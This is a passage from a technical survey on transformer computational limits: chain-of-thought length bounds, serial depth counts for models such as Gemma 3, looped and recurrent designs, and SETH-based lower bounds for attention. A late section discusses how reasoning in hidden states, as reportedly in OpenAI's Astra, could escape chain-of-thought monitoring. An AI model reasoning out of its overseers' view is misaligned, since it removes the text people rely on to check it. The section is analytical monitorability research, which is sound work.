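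Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, obtain lower bounds on chain length from a different restriction, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the text is cut, the part before the cut can influence the next token only through a summary of *a* bits, prepared without knowledge of what follows, and through *b* individual tokens that the later part selects. *a* and *b* stay fixed as the text grows. If the chain is too short for the task, there are two inputs with different answers for which the summary and the selected tokens are the same at every step. The model then writes the same chain for both and gets one of them wrong.

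Up to constant factors, the results are:

| Task | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Whether n bits contain more ones than zeros (majority) | n | n log n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Whether two of n numbers and the last one add up to zero, modulo a given number (triplet matching) | n | n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
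| Whether a path joins two of n points with m links (reachability) | m | n² | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Following k references, each leading to the next | not given | k | Tomlinson and colleagues |

The last row shows that a long input does not always require a long chain. Finding the profession of John's mother takes two tokens, no matter how many people the prompt lists.

Neither set of bounds applies directly to the transformers people use, and the two sets conflict on parity. In the BAPO model, a one-bit summary can hold the parity of everything before the cut, so parity needs no chain of thought. With real softmax attention, one head can compute majority in a single pass by averaging all the bits and comparing the result with one half. This requires numbers with about log n bits, which is more than a fixed-size summary allows but only 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The linear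 bound for majority therefore depends on how much information trained models are assumed to move at each step, and only experiments can support that assumption.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, earlier models from OpenAI and Google, on 500 instances of each task at each of six input sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, or more than 80 per input item. It still got about a quarter of the larger majority questions wrong.

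They then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on triplet matching and reachability, while 200 words were enough at size 101. The linear growth is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence that the model needed that much reasoning, because a model that works through a list item by item will show the same growth whether or not it has to. The failures under small word limits are better evidence, though tests on at most 101 items provide little information about growth at much larger sizes. On majority, GPT-5.2 often gave a wrong total without counting step by step, despite being told to reason.

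If chain length generally grows linearly with prompt length for such tasks, the extra arithmetic is moderate. By the formulas for dense attention, generating a chain as long as its prompt takes at most about three times as many operations as reading the prompt. The larger increase is in running time, because the model must run the chain's passes one after another.

### Context as a limit on computing time

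Every token of an ordinary chain stays in the context, so the context length also limits how much computation the chain can do. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with a context of S tokens cannot solve problems that take much more than S³ steps on a computer with one processor. Their proof is for masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in any order, several at a time. The limit is S³ because such a model makes at most S passes, and each pass compares all pairs of S positions. The paper adds that models that write from left to right have the same limitation. For these models, Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives a smaller limit, S², because each new token makes at most S comparisons.

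A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations to fill a million-token context, so it cannot solve a problem that needs more operations than that within the context. Suppose a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices could be solved only by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, at one operation each. Even if every operation in the model were useful, the context would have to hold about 550 billion tokens, and adding 20 more choices would make the required context a thousand times longer.

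If a model could solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, such as exam timetabling, with a chain of polynomially many tokens, running the model would be a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, and P would equal NP. So unless P equals NP, the context needed for the hardest instances grows faster than any polynomial. This argument assumes only that P and NP differ, so the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect it.

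This limit applies to worst cases, however, and a school's actual timetable may be easy. If P and NP differ, every computer program, not just a language model, takes more than polynomial time on the hardest instances. But an ordinary chain of thought also needs more memory the longer it runs, because it keeps every combination it has rejected. A conventional program can try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations while storing little more than the current one.

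### Erasing and summarising

Yang and colleagues extend the masked diffusion model so that it can turn a written token back into a blank, insert new blanks and delete them. Because the model can reuse its context, the context length it needs depends on how much memory the computation uses, and no longer on the number of steps. With a context of polynomial length, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. This class contains all of NP. Erasing doesn't reduce the number of steps, so searching 2¹⁰⁰ combinations still takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps if there is no better method.

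On Sudoku puzzles, their model reached 99.28 percent accuracy with 1.2 million parameters and only 100 training puzzles. A left-to-right model with 42 million parameters, trained on 1.8 million puzzles, reached 87.18 percent in an earlier paper. The two models differ in more than the ability to erase, so the gap in accuracy does not measure the effect of erasing alone.

Summaries give ordinary left-to-right models much the same benefit. The model writes a stretch of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer working this way can imitate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape. The transformer uses a context proportional only to s, and its total number of tokens is proportional to t plus the input length. The model's size also needs to grow only with the logarithm of s, rather than the logarithm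 of t as in an ordinary chain of thought.

The number of tokens that summaries add depends on how often the model writes them. For a computation of ten million steps, at one token each, whose state fits in 10,000 tokens, a summary every 100 steps would add a billion tokens, while one every 10,000 steps would add only ten million. With the dimensions of Llama 3 405B and dense attention, summarising every 10,000 steps takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, including those for rereading each summary. A single unbroken chain would take 4.2 × 10²⁰, or 15 times as many. Summarising at this rate doubles the number of tokens the model writes, and therefore the number of passes it makes in sequence, but the cache never holds more than 30,000 tokens. This is more than 300 times fewer than the unbroken chain requires, and takes about 15 gigabytes instead of 5 terabytes.

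Brösamle and Eckstein tested this on difficult Sudokus, training small transformers to imitate a search that fills in cells and backtracks after a contradiction. Six-layer models learned the search well when they wrote a summary of its state every 512 tokens. Models of the same size without summaries did badly on chains much shorter than 16,384 tokens, even though they had trained on chains up to that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made no visible difference. This agrees with the paper's theory that longer chains need a larger model, and not with the earlier constructions, which suggest adding precision.

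A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the hundred hardest, which each take between one and nine million tokens of search.

Sudoku suits this method unusually well because the state of the search is small, stays the same size, and the programmer knows exactly what it contains. In open-ended work, such as a long software project, nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need, and the model can recover a detail missing from the summary only if it is stored somewhere else.

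### What training finds

Constructions like Merrill and Sabharwal's prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on examples finds them, as their paper notes. The limits on what a model can compute hold however it is trained, because they apply to all possible weights.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies which problems a transformer can learn from short chains and still solve when the chains are longer. It uses an idealised learner that is given every correct chain up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits them all. The transformer's numbers have fixed precision, which rules out devices such as the layer-norm hash at unlimited length. Earlier work had shown that such a learner succeeds on longer inputs if the task can be written in C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs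 count earlier tokens of various kinds and compare the counts.

The main negative result is that, with a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, every problem that a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought is in TC0. For problems outside TC0, the idealised learner keeps failing at some longer lengths, no matter how long its training examples are. So although written steps can in principle let a model solve problems outside TC0, there is no guarantee that this ability extends past the lengths seen in training.

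Two operations cause the trouble. One is finding an item by its position, for example the 700th swap when training stopped at 500. The other is finding the latest of several entries about the same thing, such as the current value of a variable that has changed many times. The proposed remedy changes the format of the text:

- Signpost tokens give each item a unique label, which the chain repeats. If the prompt numbers its swaps and the model writes the number before each new position, attention only has to match two identical labels.
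- A value-change record gives the old and the new value at each change, as in "2 to 5". The model can then count. The ball is in the position that it has entered more often than it has left, with the starting position counted as entered once.

The paper proves that, with both changes and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. No real model has unlimited labels, but because its context window is limited, half as many labels as the window has tokens are enough. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that short examples also use labels they would otherwise never reach.

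Kraus and colleagues then trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. For parity, an ordinary chain failed on the longer inputs, while value-change records worked at up to twice the training length. For shuffles of five objects, signposts alone worked at up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value-change records improved the results further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing 7-to-70-billion-parameter open models on shuffles and logical formulas of up to 30 items.

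This supports the diagnosis, though doubling a length of 30 falls far short of the unlimited lengths in the theorem. The negative result concerns problems of every size and chains longer than those in training, so a developer can often get around it by training on longer chains. The labeling remedy is hard to apply outside formal tasks, because few real problems have an obvious list of cells and values to label.

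Erasing can also make a task easier to learn. Yang and colleagues trained a model with about 200 parameters to decide parity by repeatedly checking the first two bits and deleting any zeros or a pair of ones, until the string is used up. The model was trained only on two-bit strings but made no errors at any length they tested, because every step resembles one from its training.

The Sudoku results with summaries have the same explanation. A search of nine million tokens consists of about 18,000 segments, none longer than the segments in training. If the state to be summarised grew with the size of the problem, the segments would grow too, and the model would again have to handle lengths it was not trained on.

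## Designs that add serial computation inside the model

Summarizing or erasing earlier reasoning lets a chain of thought run longer, but each step still takes a full forward pass and gives the next step only one new token. Developers can also change the model so that it performs more serial operations before it writes each token. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many serial operations a standard transformer already performs and how much harder the change makes the model to train.

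### Counting the steps in one pass

The number of layers is a poor measure of serial depth, because designs differ in how much computation they put in each layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead. It breaks the model's arithmetic into gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Paths through the gates stop at every readable token. The serial depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights.

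Since gates add numbers in pairs, a sum of k numbers takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up. The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The count runs as follows:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, at depth 2.
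2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), adds the products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), at depth 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), at depth 3.

The total is 9. The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest, with one billion weights, has 26 layers, of which 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and four attend to the whole context. In each layer, the longest path spends 53 steps on attention plus 2 log₂ of the number of tokens attended to, 68 on four operations that rescale the vectors, 28 on the feed-forward block and 2 on additions. That makes 169 for a layer that sees 512 tokens, and 151 + 2 log₂ n for a layer that sees all n. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add 48. Altogether:

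serial depth of Gemma 3 1B ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ n

At the smaller model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound on depth is 4,490, of which the context length contributes only 120. For the 27-billion-weight model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ n, or 11,662 at 128,000 tokens. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights as the smaller one but only 2.6 times the depth.

All of these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network this size is probably intractable, so the true depth may be much lower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to automate the count. It gives 5,728 for the smallest model, 28 percent more than the 4,490 they calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) get 1,954 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Depths are comparable only when they are calculated under the same rules,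 and this count uses a different unit, gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it doesn't correct the 4,490.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than dense models. Their automated count gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion weights per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which is dense. But the mixture-of-experts model also has fewer layers (28 to Gemma's 48), and they evaluated it at only 512 tokens, so the use of experts may explain only part of the difference.

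### How depth grows in other designs

The formulas below leave out constant factors. L is the number of layers, d the width and n the number of tokens.

| Design | Serial depth | Can train on all tokens of a text at once |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log n + log d) | yes |
| Transformer whose layers all run k times per token | kL(log n + log d) | yes |
| Recurrent network | (L + n) log d | no |
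| Transformer that feeds its hidden state back T times | TL(log n + log d) | no |

In a transformer, each layer adds up contributions from up to n tokens and d numbers, which takes log n and log d rounds, respectively. In a recurrent network, a path can go up to the next layer at most L times and across to the next token at most n times, and each move takes about log d rounds. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B and a full context, these formulas give about 680 rounds for the transformer and 360,000 for the recurrent network.

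Feeding hidden states back into the model adds even more serial computation. COCONUT, a design from Meta, uses the last layer's output vector as the next input to the first layer, without drawing a token in between. A path can then pass through all the layers repeatedly. A thousand such steps in a model like Gemma 3 1B would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. This count assumes that nobody can read the vectors, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that some of them might translate into words.

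A newer design keeps the written token and sends the vector along with it. In the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, propose, the next input is

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the last layer's vector, e is the vector for the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, so the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. The model still writes ordinary text, and the design adds less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

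Wang and colleagues state that this adds no asymptotic depth, which seems to contradict the table, but the two count paths differently. Wang and colleagues include paths through written tokens, so a chain of T tokens through L layers has a depth of about TL in any transformer. Brown-Cohen's measure stops each path at a readable token, so it gives about L for an ordinary transformer and about TL for the full-bandwidth version. For complexity classes, the relevant count is the one that includes written tokens. A model that feeds its state back for polynomially many steps still solves only problems in P, as an ordinary chain of thought does. But it can use fewer tokens, because a state that would take thousands of tokens to write out can pass to the next step as one vector.

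### What recurrence costs in training

During training, the whole text is already available, so a transformer can predict token 501 from the real token 500 without waiting for its own prediction. This lets it process every position at the same time. If the input at position 501 also contains the hidden state from position 500, the model must finish position 500 first. A training text of 8,000 tokens then takes 8,000 passes in a row. Extra processors can work on other texts in the meantime, but they can't reduce the number of consecutive passes each text needs.

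Wang and colleagues approximate feedback between tokens by training with a few parallel passes. They run the whole text through the model, shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the whole text again. Each pass processes all the tokens in parallel, and k passes carry information across k − 1 tokens. In one experiment, 75 percent of the training batches had one pass, 22 percent had two and 3 percent had three. The resulting model stayed stable over 30 rounds of feedback, whereas a model trained without the three-pass batches became unstable when feedback continued for longer than in training.

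The models have a billion weights and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often reasoned in fewer words. However, on the schedule above, the average batch goes through the model 1.28 times, so the saving in training computation is only about 15 percent.

These models also probably do not use much of the depth their design allows. After three parallel passes, further passes hardly changed the vectors, so three passes come close to what the token-by-token recurrence would produce. This suggests that a circuit about three times as deep as an ordinary transformer could reproduce most of what the trained model does. The training also never adjusted the feedback over more than two tokens. A model trained over longer stretches might learn to use more depth, but less of the training could run in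 parallel.

A looped transformer repeats its layers for all tokens at the same time, so training takes more computation but doesn't have to process the text token by token. Its depth grows only in proportion to the number of repetitions, but about log n repetitions are enough for the cup problem.

### Why Mamba has the same limit as a transformer

State-space models such as Mamba seem to be an exception, because they keep a running summary as a recurrent network does, yet train in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal's proof that they are also confined to TC0 explains how both can be true. In Mamba, each number h in the summary changes by a linear rule,

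h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t and b_t depend on the layer's input at position t but never on h. Starting from zero, the summary after three tokens is a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃. All the a's and b's are available from the start, so a circuit can compute every product at the same time and then add them up. TC0 circuits can multiply and add n numbers, however large n is. A true recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token, which prevents this rearrangement. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even when software runs it one token at a time.

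The restriction loosens if the numbers in the summary can mix. Suppose the summary is a list of five numbers that marks the position of the ball, and a matrix A_t replaces the single multiplier a_t. Each swap of two cups is then one multiplication by a matrix that exchanges two entries. DeltaNet, another linear design, uses matrices of the form

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, and the model computes the number β and the vector k, of length 1, from the current token. If β is 2 and k has the entries 1/√2 in position 1, −1/√2 in position 3 and 0 elsewhere, A exchanges entries 1 and 3 exactly. One layer can then track the ball through any number of swaps, which no transformer of fixed depth can do in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, where the matrix only blends the two entries, so the result needs a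 version that allows β to reach 2.

Training can still run in parallel because the matrices don't depend on the summary, so a circuit can multiply them in pairs, just as it merges shuffles. Such designs therefore get past the transformer's limit with a modest increase in depth, though a fixed-size summary causes difficulties on tasks that compare every part of a long text with every other. Sheffield and colleagues report that Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, already uses a relative of DeltaNet and has considerably more serial depth per layer than ordinary transformers.

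### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, planning and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper calls a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. The cup problem is parallel by this definition because it takes only about log n rounds. The hypothesis concerns harder problems, and it assumes that some problems in P are not parallel, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

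One example from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a table of eight entries sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This system can imitate any computer program, and predicting a cell many steps ahead is among the hardest problems in P. If a parallel algorithm could always make that prediction quickly, every problem in P could be solved quickly in parallel. Idealised billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so the same reasoning applies to predicting many colliding objects. Liu and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems, even approximately optimal behaviour takes serial computation.

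They also collect experiments by other groups. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of thought scored higher than a majority vote over several short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096.

The experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it closely. A majority vote is a weak way to use parallel computation, because the chains never exchange partial results. The deeper walking network may have done better because it was easier to train for that task, since neither network is close to the depth at which the theorems apply. The theory also has a gap. Liu and colleagues compare school mathematics problems to evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations. That task is inherently serial if the circuit can be any size, but a typical school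 problem takes only a few operations. They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most instances in practice, or come close enough to the right answer. They add that for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is done serially.

Running a model many times in a row doesn't always add serial computation. Diffusion models start from noise and refine an output over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step is a TC0 computation and the output has a fixed size, the whole process stays in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The error shrinks in proportion to the output's dimension divided by the number of steps, so for a fixed dimension, a constant number of steps comes close enough to the final answer. The theorem doesn't cover outputs that grow with the problem, so it is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results on masked diffusion,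 where the model writes intermediate results into a context that grows with the problem.

### Forecasts of a change in architecture

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, predicted that leading developers would move to models that reason in recurrent hidden states. Others expected architectures to stay much the same because parallel training is efficient.

Open-weight models have so far mostly followed the second path. Sheffield and colleagues find that the serial depth of these models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If developers increase that number with the square root of training computation, following standard scaling rules, depth grows as the eighth root of training computation. With training computation growing fivefold a year, depth grows about 22 percent a year and doubles every three to four years. No open-weight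 model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on the researchers' scale, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

The measure has flaws at the top of the range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely because each of its 61 layers runs a long normalisation routine twice, which adds 12,200 steps in total. The routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't contain reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the score as a misclassification.

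Models' abilities have grown quickly even though their depth has grown slowly. The time horizon that Redwood Research measured for answers without written reasoning has doubled three to five times as fast as depth would at the open-weight rate. The two figures come from different sets of models, but if frontier models deepened at anything like that rate, most of the improvement within a single pass came from using the available steps better.

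The clearest sign of a change is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI used looping in part of the model, and that its researchers responded to criticism by saying they had limited how much they used it. Safety researchers worry because serial reasoning in hidden states leaves no text for people to check. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". Looping alone would be a smaller step than *AI 2027* predicted, because it doesn't require passing the last layer's vector to the next token.

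OpenAI has published no depth figure. Sheffield and colleagues quote its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At 22 percent a year, depth would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, so the statement is consistent with ordinary scaling. It is also consistent with a sudden jump. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it if those were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower.

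MBaert (2026) also objects, in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, that the statement doesn't specify whether the depth is per token or over a whole output. In some looped designs, all repetitions share one KV cache, so the first repetition for a new token can read what the last repetition stored for an earlier one. A path of serial computation can then pass through the loop again at every token. Even with a limit on repetitions per token, the depth over the whole output could grow in proportion to its length.

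## Why exact attention needs quadratic time

Extra serial depth does not reduce the main computational load of a long context. For a prompt of n tokens, each head in dense attention makes about n²/2 comparisons, but it doesn't have to output them. For a million tokens with 128 numbers per vector, the queries, keys and values hold 384 million numbers and the output holds 128 million, while the full table of scores would have 10¹² entries. An algorithm that computed the output without computing every score could in principle run in time proportional to n.

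Without the softmax, such an algorithm exists. A token's output would then be the sum of (q · k)v over all keys k and their values v, where q is the token's query. Multiplying each key by its value and adding the results gives a single table of 128 × 128 numbers, which can be computed once and used for every query. Linear attention works this way. According to *Log-Linear Attention* (2025), it runs in linear time with constant memory, but early versions generally did worse than softmax attention. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so the query can no longer be separated from the key and the sum can't be rearranged in this way.

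Since 2022, theorists have proved that if a conjecture about logic formulas is true, then in most cases of interest no method can compute exact attention in truly subquadratic time. Truly subquadratic means that the time grows as n to a fixed power below 2, such as n^1.9.

### From a logic formula to attention

A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses about N variables that can each be true or false. Each clause joins up to k conditions with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes 2^N steps. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) gives the running time of known algorithms as about 2^((1 − c/k)N), where c is a constant. Their advantage over exhaustive search therefore disappears as k grows. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that this is unavoidable,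 meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)N) steps.

Attention is linked to the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two of n vectors of zeros and ones are orthogonal, meaning that they never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no truly subquadratic algorithm exists once the vectors' length is a large enough multiple of log n.

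Ryan Williams proved in 2005 that SETH implies this conjecture. He split the variables into two halves and listed every assignment of each half. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Each half has n = 2^(N/2) assignments, so solving the vector problem in n^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps, for every k. By a standard lemma, Williams could assume that the number of clauses is proportional to N, and therefore to log n.

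The clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y" are all satisfied only when x and y are both true. Splitting the variables into two halves, x and y, gives four vectors, one for each truth value of each variable. Two extra entries in each vector, 10 for x and 01 for y, prevent two assignments of the same variable from counting as a pair.

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, show how one attention head finds an orthogonal pair:

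1. Add one vector that contains only zeros.
2. Set the score of each pair of vectors to −3 ln n times their overlap, the number of positions where both have a 1. With n = 4, the softmax gives an overlap of 0 a weight of 1, an overlap of 1 a weight of 1/64, and an overlap of 2 a weight of 1/4,096, before it scales the weights to sum to one.
3. Use the number of ones in each vector as its value.
4. Look for an output of at least 1/(n + 1), here 0.2, ignoring the output of the added vector.

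| Half-assignment | Vector | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true | 01010 | 2 | 1.03 |
| x false | 10110 | 3 | 0.10 |
| y true | 00101 | 2 | 1.03 |
| y false | 11001 | 3 | 0.10 |

The two outputs above 0.2 belong to the orthogonal pair, which encodes the satisfying assignment. The added zero vector overlaps with nothing, so it has a weight of 1 and a value of 0 for every token. It pulls a token's output close to zero unless another vector also has no overlap with that token. If the formula had a fourth clause, "not x or not y", no assignment would satisfy it, and all four outputs would be 0.13. The method also works with a mask that hides later tokens, provided the zero vector comes first, because the later vector of an orthogonal pair can still attend to the earlier one.

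Preparing the vectors and reading the outputs takes time roughly proportional to n, so a truly subquadratic algorithm for attention would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem in truly subquadratic time. That would make it possible to solve k-SAT fast enough to contradict SETH. For a formula with 40 variables, each half of the variables has about a million assignments, so computing attention over two million tokens can be as hard as checking all 2⁴⁰ assignments one by one.

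### Where the quadratic bound begins

The first such bounds came from Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*. Assuming SETH, they proved that softmax attention takes essentially quadratic time if the head dimension, the number of entries in each query and key, grows faster than log n. This holds for exact outputs and for outputs with a relative error of up to any fixed percentage below 100. Even the approximate outputs require great precision, because the outputs in the proof can be tiny and the error allowed shrinks with them. They also proved that if each token attends only to a window of w neighbours, the cost can't fall much below nw.

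Duman Keles and colleagues also gave a fast approximation that replaces the exponential with a polynomial of degree p, which lets the sums be rearranged as in linear attention. Its running time is linear in n but grows as the head dimension to the power p. With a head dimension of 128, and ignoring constant factors, the approximation is faster than dense attention beyond about 16,000 tokens for degree 2, but only beyond about two million for degree 3.

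The degree has to be about as large as the largest score, and this determines when attention can be computed quickly. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Alman and Song (2023) assume that no entry of a query or key exceeds B in absolute value, and that the head dimension is proportional to log n. If B grows more slowly than √log n, their algorithm takes almost linear time. If B is on the order of √log n, they prove that no truly subquadratic algorithm exists under SETH.

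At the threshold, the entries become large enough for a head to single out one token. For one key among a million to receive half of the attention, its score must exceed the others' by ln 10⁶, or about 13.8. Alman and Song divide each dot product by the head dimension, so scores lie between −B² and B², and a gap of 13.8 requires B to be at least 2.6. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* that attention is nearly uniform when the entries are much smaller. Alman and Song's algorithm is therefore fast only where attention can do little more than average the tokens' values. *Poly-attention* (2026) gives a similar near-linear algorithm for a variant that relates three tokens at a time, again with bounded entries.

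Gupta and colleagues allow large entries and limit the head dimension instead. If queries and keys are single numbers, a positive query's scores rise with the key, so the keys that matter are at one end of a sorted list. Keys that score far enough below the best one can be ignored, because even together they add almost nothing. A low-degree polynomial can then approximate the exponential over the short remaining range of scores, and precomputed sums over the sorted list give each output quickly. With d entries per query and key, finding the relevant keys is harder, and the total time becomes about n^(2 − 1/d), or n^1.5 for two entries.

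This is truly subquadratic for any fixed head dimension. But at d = 128 and a million tokens, it reduces the time by a factor of only n^(1/128), or about 1.11, and hidden factors probably cancel that reduction. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under SETH, attention needs essentially n² time even when d grows as slowly as 2 raised to a multiple of log* n, where log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1 or less. Log* n is 5 for a million and still 5 for 2^65,536.

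### Many heads and layers

A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in total. Lower bounds for a single head leave open whether computing many heads together could take much less time than computing them separately. Matrix multiplication allows this kind of saving. Multiplying an n × n matrix by n different vectors one at a time takes about n³ steps, but a fast matrix multiplication algorithm can process all n vectors together in about n^2.372 steps.

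Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* that, under SETH, a transformer with L layers of H heads each needs essentially LHn² time when its vectors have length at least of the order of log n, so computing the heads together does not avoid quadratic time for each head. The proof uses a three-list version of the orthogonal vectors problem, where the task is to find one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in all three. The input contains the first two lists, and each head's weights contain one vector from the third. The head sets a key's entries to zero wherever its own vector has a 0, so each head solves a different two-list problem. Adding the heads' outputs shows whether any of them found a solution.

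Saha and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture about SAT, that a transformer whose vectors are as long as the text takes about as many steps as LH separate matrix multiplications. The proof assumes that multiplying n × n matrices takes more than about n² steps and that the algorithm uses only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms.

These proofs use weights that make every head perform a different computation. Training may not produce such weights. Duman Keles and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention patterns often repeat across heads and layers, so a model can reuse scores it has already computed.

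### Comparing many documents

Faster replacements for attention, such as Mamba, don't have to reproduce the outputs of softmax attention, so a lower bound on computing attention doesn't show that they are less capable. Alman and Yu therefore prove lower bounds for document similarity tasks. They represent each document as a vector that records which of ℓ keywords it contains. The similarity of two documents is the number of keywords they share divided by the square root of the product of their keyword counts. For example, two documents with 4 and 9 keywords that share 3 have a similarity of 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5.

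Finding the least similar pair is at least as hard as the orthogonal vectors problem, because a similarity of 0 means the vectors are orthogonal. Approximating the minimum similarity within a multiplicative factor is just as hard, since any multiple of 0 is still 0. Proving that the most similar pair is also hard to find takes a longer argument and more keywords, though still fewer than any fixed power of n. Under SETH, no algorithm solves either problem in truly subquadratic time. Any model whose total running time is truly subquadratic must therefore give wrong answers on some inputs once n is large enough, whatever its architecture or training.

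A transformer can make these comparisons because attention already compares all pairs. Alman and Yu prove that a single head, with a feed-forward network before and after it, can decide whether any two of n documents reach a given similarity. The construction resembles the one for orthogonal vectors, and its weights are simple. But it takes each document as a ready-made vector. A language model reading ordinary text would also have to collect each document's keywords before the comparison and report which pair it found afterward.

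The theorem doesn't give the length at which a faster model starts to fail, and limits on time may matter only at enormous lengths. If a model with the weights of Llama 3 405B used linear attention, it would still spend about 810 billion operations per token on its weights. Comparing two documents on 100 keywords takes about 200 operations, so with one token per document, the model would have enough operations to compare every pair in a set of up to about eight billion documents.

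Memory runs out much earlier. Llama has 8 sets of keys and values in each of its 126 layers. With linear attention, each set would need one table of 128 × 128 numbers, or 16.5 million numbers in total. At 16 bits each, these can store the keywords of at most 2.6 million documents. If any earlier document might match a later one, the model has to store the keywords of all of them.

### Worst cases and ordinary text

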